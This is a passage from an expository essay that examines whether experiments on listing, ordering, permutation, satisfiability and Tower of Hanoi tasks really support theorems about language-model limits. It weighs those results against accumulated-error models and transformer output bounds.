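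| 64 | 27% | 62% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 21% |
| 243 | 0.7% | 2% |

This imaginary model has no complexity barrier, yet it would usually pass at length six and fail at length seven, as GPT-4 did. The 2 percent error rate is only an illustration, because nobody can work out the real rates from pass-or-fail results. No single rate would fit all five models. Llama 2, which failed on eight strings, must have had a much higher rate, and GPT-4 Turbo would have been lucky to produce its list of 243 at 2 percent.

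Small improvements in reliability make a large difference to such a model. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) distinguishes step accuracy, the share of steps that are correct, from task accuracy, the share of tasks completed without a mistake. It defines the horizon length as the first step at which task accuracy drops below a threshold, usually 50 percent. If errors are independent, a step accuracy of 98 percent gives a horizon of 35 steps, and 99.9 percent gives 693.

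Real errors are not quite independent. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, report that the simple formula fits their data poorly. They propose that small errors in attention, the mechanism by which a transformer weighs earlier tokens, accumulate until they push the model toward a wrong token. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. For q = 2, accuracy on a task of length c is 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)), which stays near perfect for longer than under the simple formula and then falls more steeply. If r is set to give the table's 27 percent at 64 strings, this formula gives 99 percent at 16 strings instead of 72.

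They tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. The eight tasks included reversing a list, adding and multiplying long numbers, and writing out the moves of a puzzle. A program can do each of them in polynomial time, but the models' accuracy still fell as the tasks got longer, and the formula fitted in almost every case. It failed completely for plain addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro, perhaps because that model used different methods for different lengths. When the prompt prescribed a method, the formula fitted.

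Raju and Netrapalli also reduced the errors by changing the prompt. When they told Gemini 2.5 Flash to treat numbers as polynomials, a method that labels each digit with its place, it multiplied more accurately than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt. A new prompt can't change the complexity of multiplication, so complexity had not caused the errors it removed.

### The ordering test

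The test of the theorem on orderings differs from the theorem even more. In the proof, a separate order is constructed for each model to make it fail. The model is trained on all pairs of earlier strings, then asked about two new ones. In the test, all five models were given the same ordinary order of the numbers, with examples in the prompt and no training. Half of the test cases used only strings from the examples. The theorem doesn't cover such cases, because its training data would already contain the answers.

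When both strings appear in the examples, a program can start at one string and follow the examples upward until it reaches the other or runs out of examples. With examples up to 16, this takes at most 16 steps if they link neighbouring numbers. The search takes polynomial time for any set of examples.

Another result in the paper implies that a model can learn this order. Theorem E3, the learnability result behind the character-position task, covers every class of functions that a program can list (a computably enumerable class). The polynomial-time functions form such a class, since a program can list every pairing of a program with a polynomial time limit and stop each program when its time is up. The order in the test belongs to this class because comparing two binary numbers takes about as many steps as they have digits. This is consistent with the theorem on orderings, which shows only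 that no single model can learn every computable order.

The strict scoring makes it hard to tell how badly the models did. A model that judges each statement with 90 percent accuracy passes 72 percent of the time, but the pass rate falls to 29 percent at 80 percent accuracy and 8 percent at 70.

The results do put a rough upper limit on the models' accuracy, though. Five models at two sizes make ten cases in which both strings appeared in the examples, and the models failed all ten. If errors are independent, models with 80 percent accuracy would fail all ten about 3 percent of the time, and models with 70 percent accuracy about 42 percent of the time. So the models were probably not all as accurate as 80 percent, but the results don't show that they were guessing.

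### Failure on a task that models can learn

Xu and colleagues use the character-position task as an example of something a model can learn, yet no model could find the fifth character of a 256-character string. Failure on one of these tests is therefore not enough to show a computational limit. They attribute this failure to gaps in the training data or unrealized potential, which could also explain the failures on the other two tasks.

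Besides the fixed answers and the lack of fine-tuning, the revised paper lists as a limitation that it does not account for hallucinations on problems within a model's computational capabilities. This limitation applies to all three tests, since a polynomial-time program can list 128 strings, judge the order and find a character. The lack of fine-tuning matters most for the ordering task, because the theorem is about what a model can learn from training. Xu and colleagues say the limitations are not critical to the question they answer, which is fair for the proofs but not for the claim that the tests validate them.

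### Newer models on lists and satisfiability

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the three tests on newer models, or a close variant of the disguised ordering. The closest thing to a second listing test is in *PEA*, where Wang, Weng and colleagues (2025) asked three OpenAI models to write out every permutation (possible order) of four to seven random three-character strings. The table shows the average share of permutations that appeared in the replies over three trials.

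| Strings | Permutations | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 120 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 720 | 84.9% | 34.1% | 13.6% |
| 7 | 5,040 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

All three models listed the 120 permutations of five strings without missing one. Without separators, that list has 1,800 characters, twice as many as the 128-string list that all five of Xu and colleagues' models had failed to produce. The scoring was a little more lenient, because coverage does not penalize wrong or repeated entries.

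Ability alone does not explain the drop at 720. o1 listed far less than GPT-4o here, although it did much better on the study's reasoning tasks when both answered directly. Wang and colleagues found that the models tended to reply to larger requests with Python code or instructions instead of a list.

They also tested satisfiability, one of the NP-complete tasks in Xu and colleagues' table, on 199 formulas with three or four variables per clause. Asked directly, GPT-4o solved 1, o1-mini 76 and o1 123. All three solved all 199 when they wrote a program and a computer ran it. The models also did very well on formulas with two variables per clause, which a program can solve in polynomial time.

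Success on the easy version and failure on the hard one looks like the pattern the theory predicts, but P ≠ NP does not imply that a model must fail on formulas this small. They were small enough for brute force, since the programs simply tried possible assignments and needed about a tenth of a second or less per formula.

### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

In 2025, researchers argued over a similar failure on another task with an exponentially long answer. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple asked reasoning models for the complete list of moves and allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 up to 64,000 tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved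 the puzzle with five disks (31 moves), but the models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks (127 or 255 moves). Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a fundamental limit on reasoning.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by the model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the failures on the test design. Some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and in someone else's replication, a model had cut short its list of Tower of Hanoi moves to keep the answer from getting too long. Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. The models were highly accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, although there were few trials.

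Output limits don't explain most of the collapse. The moves for 12 disks fit into 64,000 tokens by Lawsen's own corrected estimate of ten tokens per move. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the unsolvable puzzles and replied that the first wrong move comes early, around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. An answer that was only cut short would have been correct up to the cutoff. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports a retest with up to eight disks and 30,000 tokens in which no answer was cut short.

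An early wrong move does not show a complexity barrier either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct Hanoi moves, but it went wrong after about four moves of a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the model had seen fewer examples of that puzzle in training, and they note that comparisons of computational complexity don't hold at such small sizes. Such comparisons need the same caution for lists of seven-character strings.

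Accumulated error fits the evidence better. Shojaee and colleagues found that giving models the algorithm did not help, and that the collapse remained when DeepSeek R1 chose tokens without randomness. Both findings are compatible with errors that arise in attention. Raju and Netrapalli also supplied an algorithm for a ten-disk puzzle, and the models' accuracy followed their error formula.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that handles each move as a separate task, discards suspicious replies and chooses the move by a vote among several replies. It completed more than a million steps without a mistake. This is consistent with the lower bound, because the number of model calls grows exponentially with the number of disks. Voting could also help with listing. At an error rate of 2 percent per string, a majority vote among three independent attempts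 would be wrong about 0.12 percent of the time. The chance of a perfect list of 128 strings would rise from 7.5 percent to about 86 percent.

These studies used models from 2024 and 2025, so limits such as 120 permutations or eight disks are probably out of date.

### How many different replies a transformer can give

A more recent theorem limits transformers without referring to running time. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, ICML 2026) starts from the fact that a model that always picks the most likely token gives one reply per prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰⁰ possible prompts of 200 tokens but 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ possible replies of 1,000 tokens, so 200-token prompts can't produce most 1,000-token replies.

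Their theorem also covers prompts made of arbitrary vectors (lists of numbers) instead of words. If each vector has d numbers, bounded in size by r and distinguishable only down to a precision ε, then prompts of m vectors can produce at most (1 + 2r/ε)^(dm) different replies. Beyond a length proportional to m, the share of sequences that the transformer can produce shrinks exponentially as the sequences get longer.

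To test this, Meyer and colleagues searched for one to five vectors that would make a model reproduce a given text exactly. The longest text for which this worked half the time grew almost linearly with the number of vectors. The theoretical limit was about 8 to 20 times higher than the measured one, and about 5 to 11 times higher after they refined their assumptions. The model could reproduce longer book excerpts than random strings, probably because it can use the excerpts' structure.

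This bound does not explain the failure at n = 7. It limits how many replies are possible but not which ones, and the listing task for lengths one to seven needs only seven very regular replies. Their second theorem is more relevant because it shows that, under a stronger assumption about precision, a transformer has only finitely many possible replies, however long the prompt. Listing needs a different reply for every n, so such a transformer must fail from some length onward even with unlimited time. But the limit on the number of replies is far too high to predict a failure at any practical length. The theorem does not apply to transformers that simulate every Turing machine, because they can tell unlimited numbers of prompts apart, which the assumption rules out.

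Meyer and colleagues also trained models to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens and then gave them longer ones. Accuracy stayed near 100 percent up to a certain length and then fell abruptly. A program can copy a string in linear time, so this experiment is close to the control that the listing test lacked. It shows that models can fail suddenly on long answers even when the task is easy.

### Proofs that a computer can check

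Xu and colleagues conclude from their table of tasks that people should always scrutinize models' answers to mathematical and logical questions. In 2026, models produced major proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

The theory does not rule out such results, because its lower bounds apply to programs that must answer every question of a certain kind, and a mathematician needs a proof of only one statement. With a Lean proof, readers don't have to trust the model's reasoning, though they still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means.
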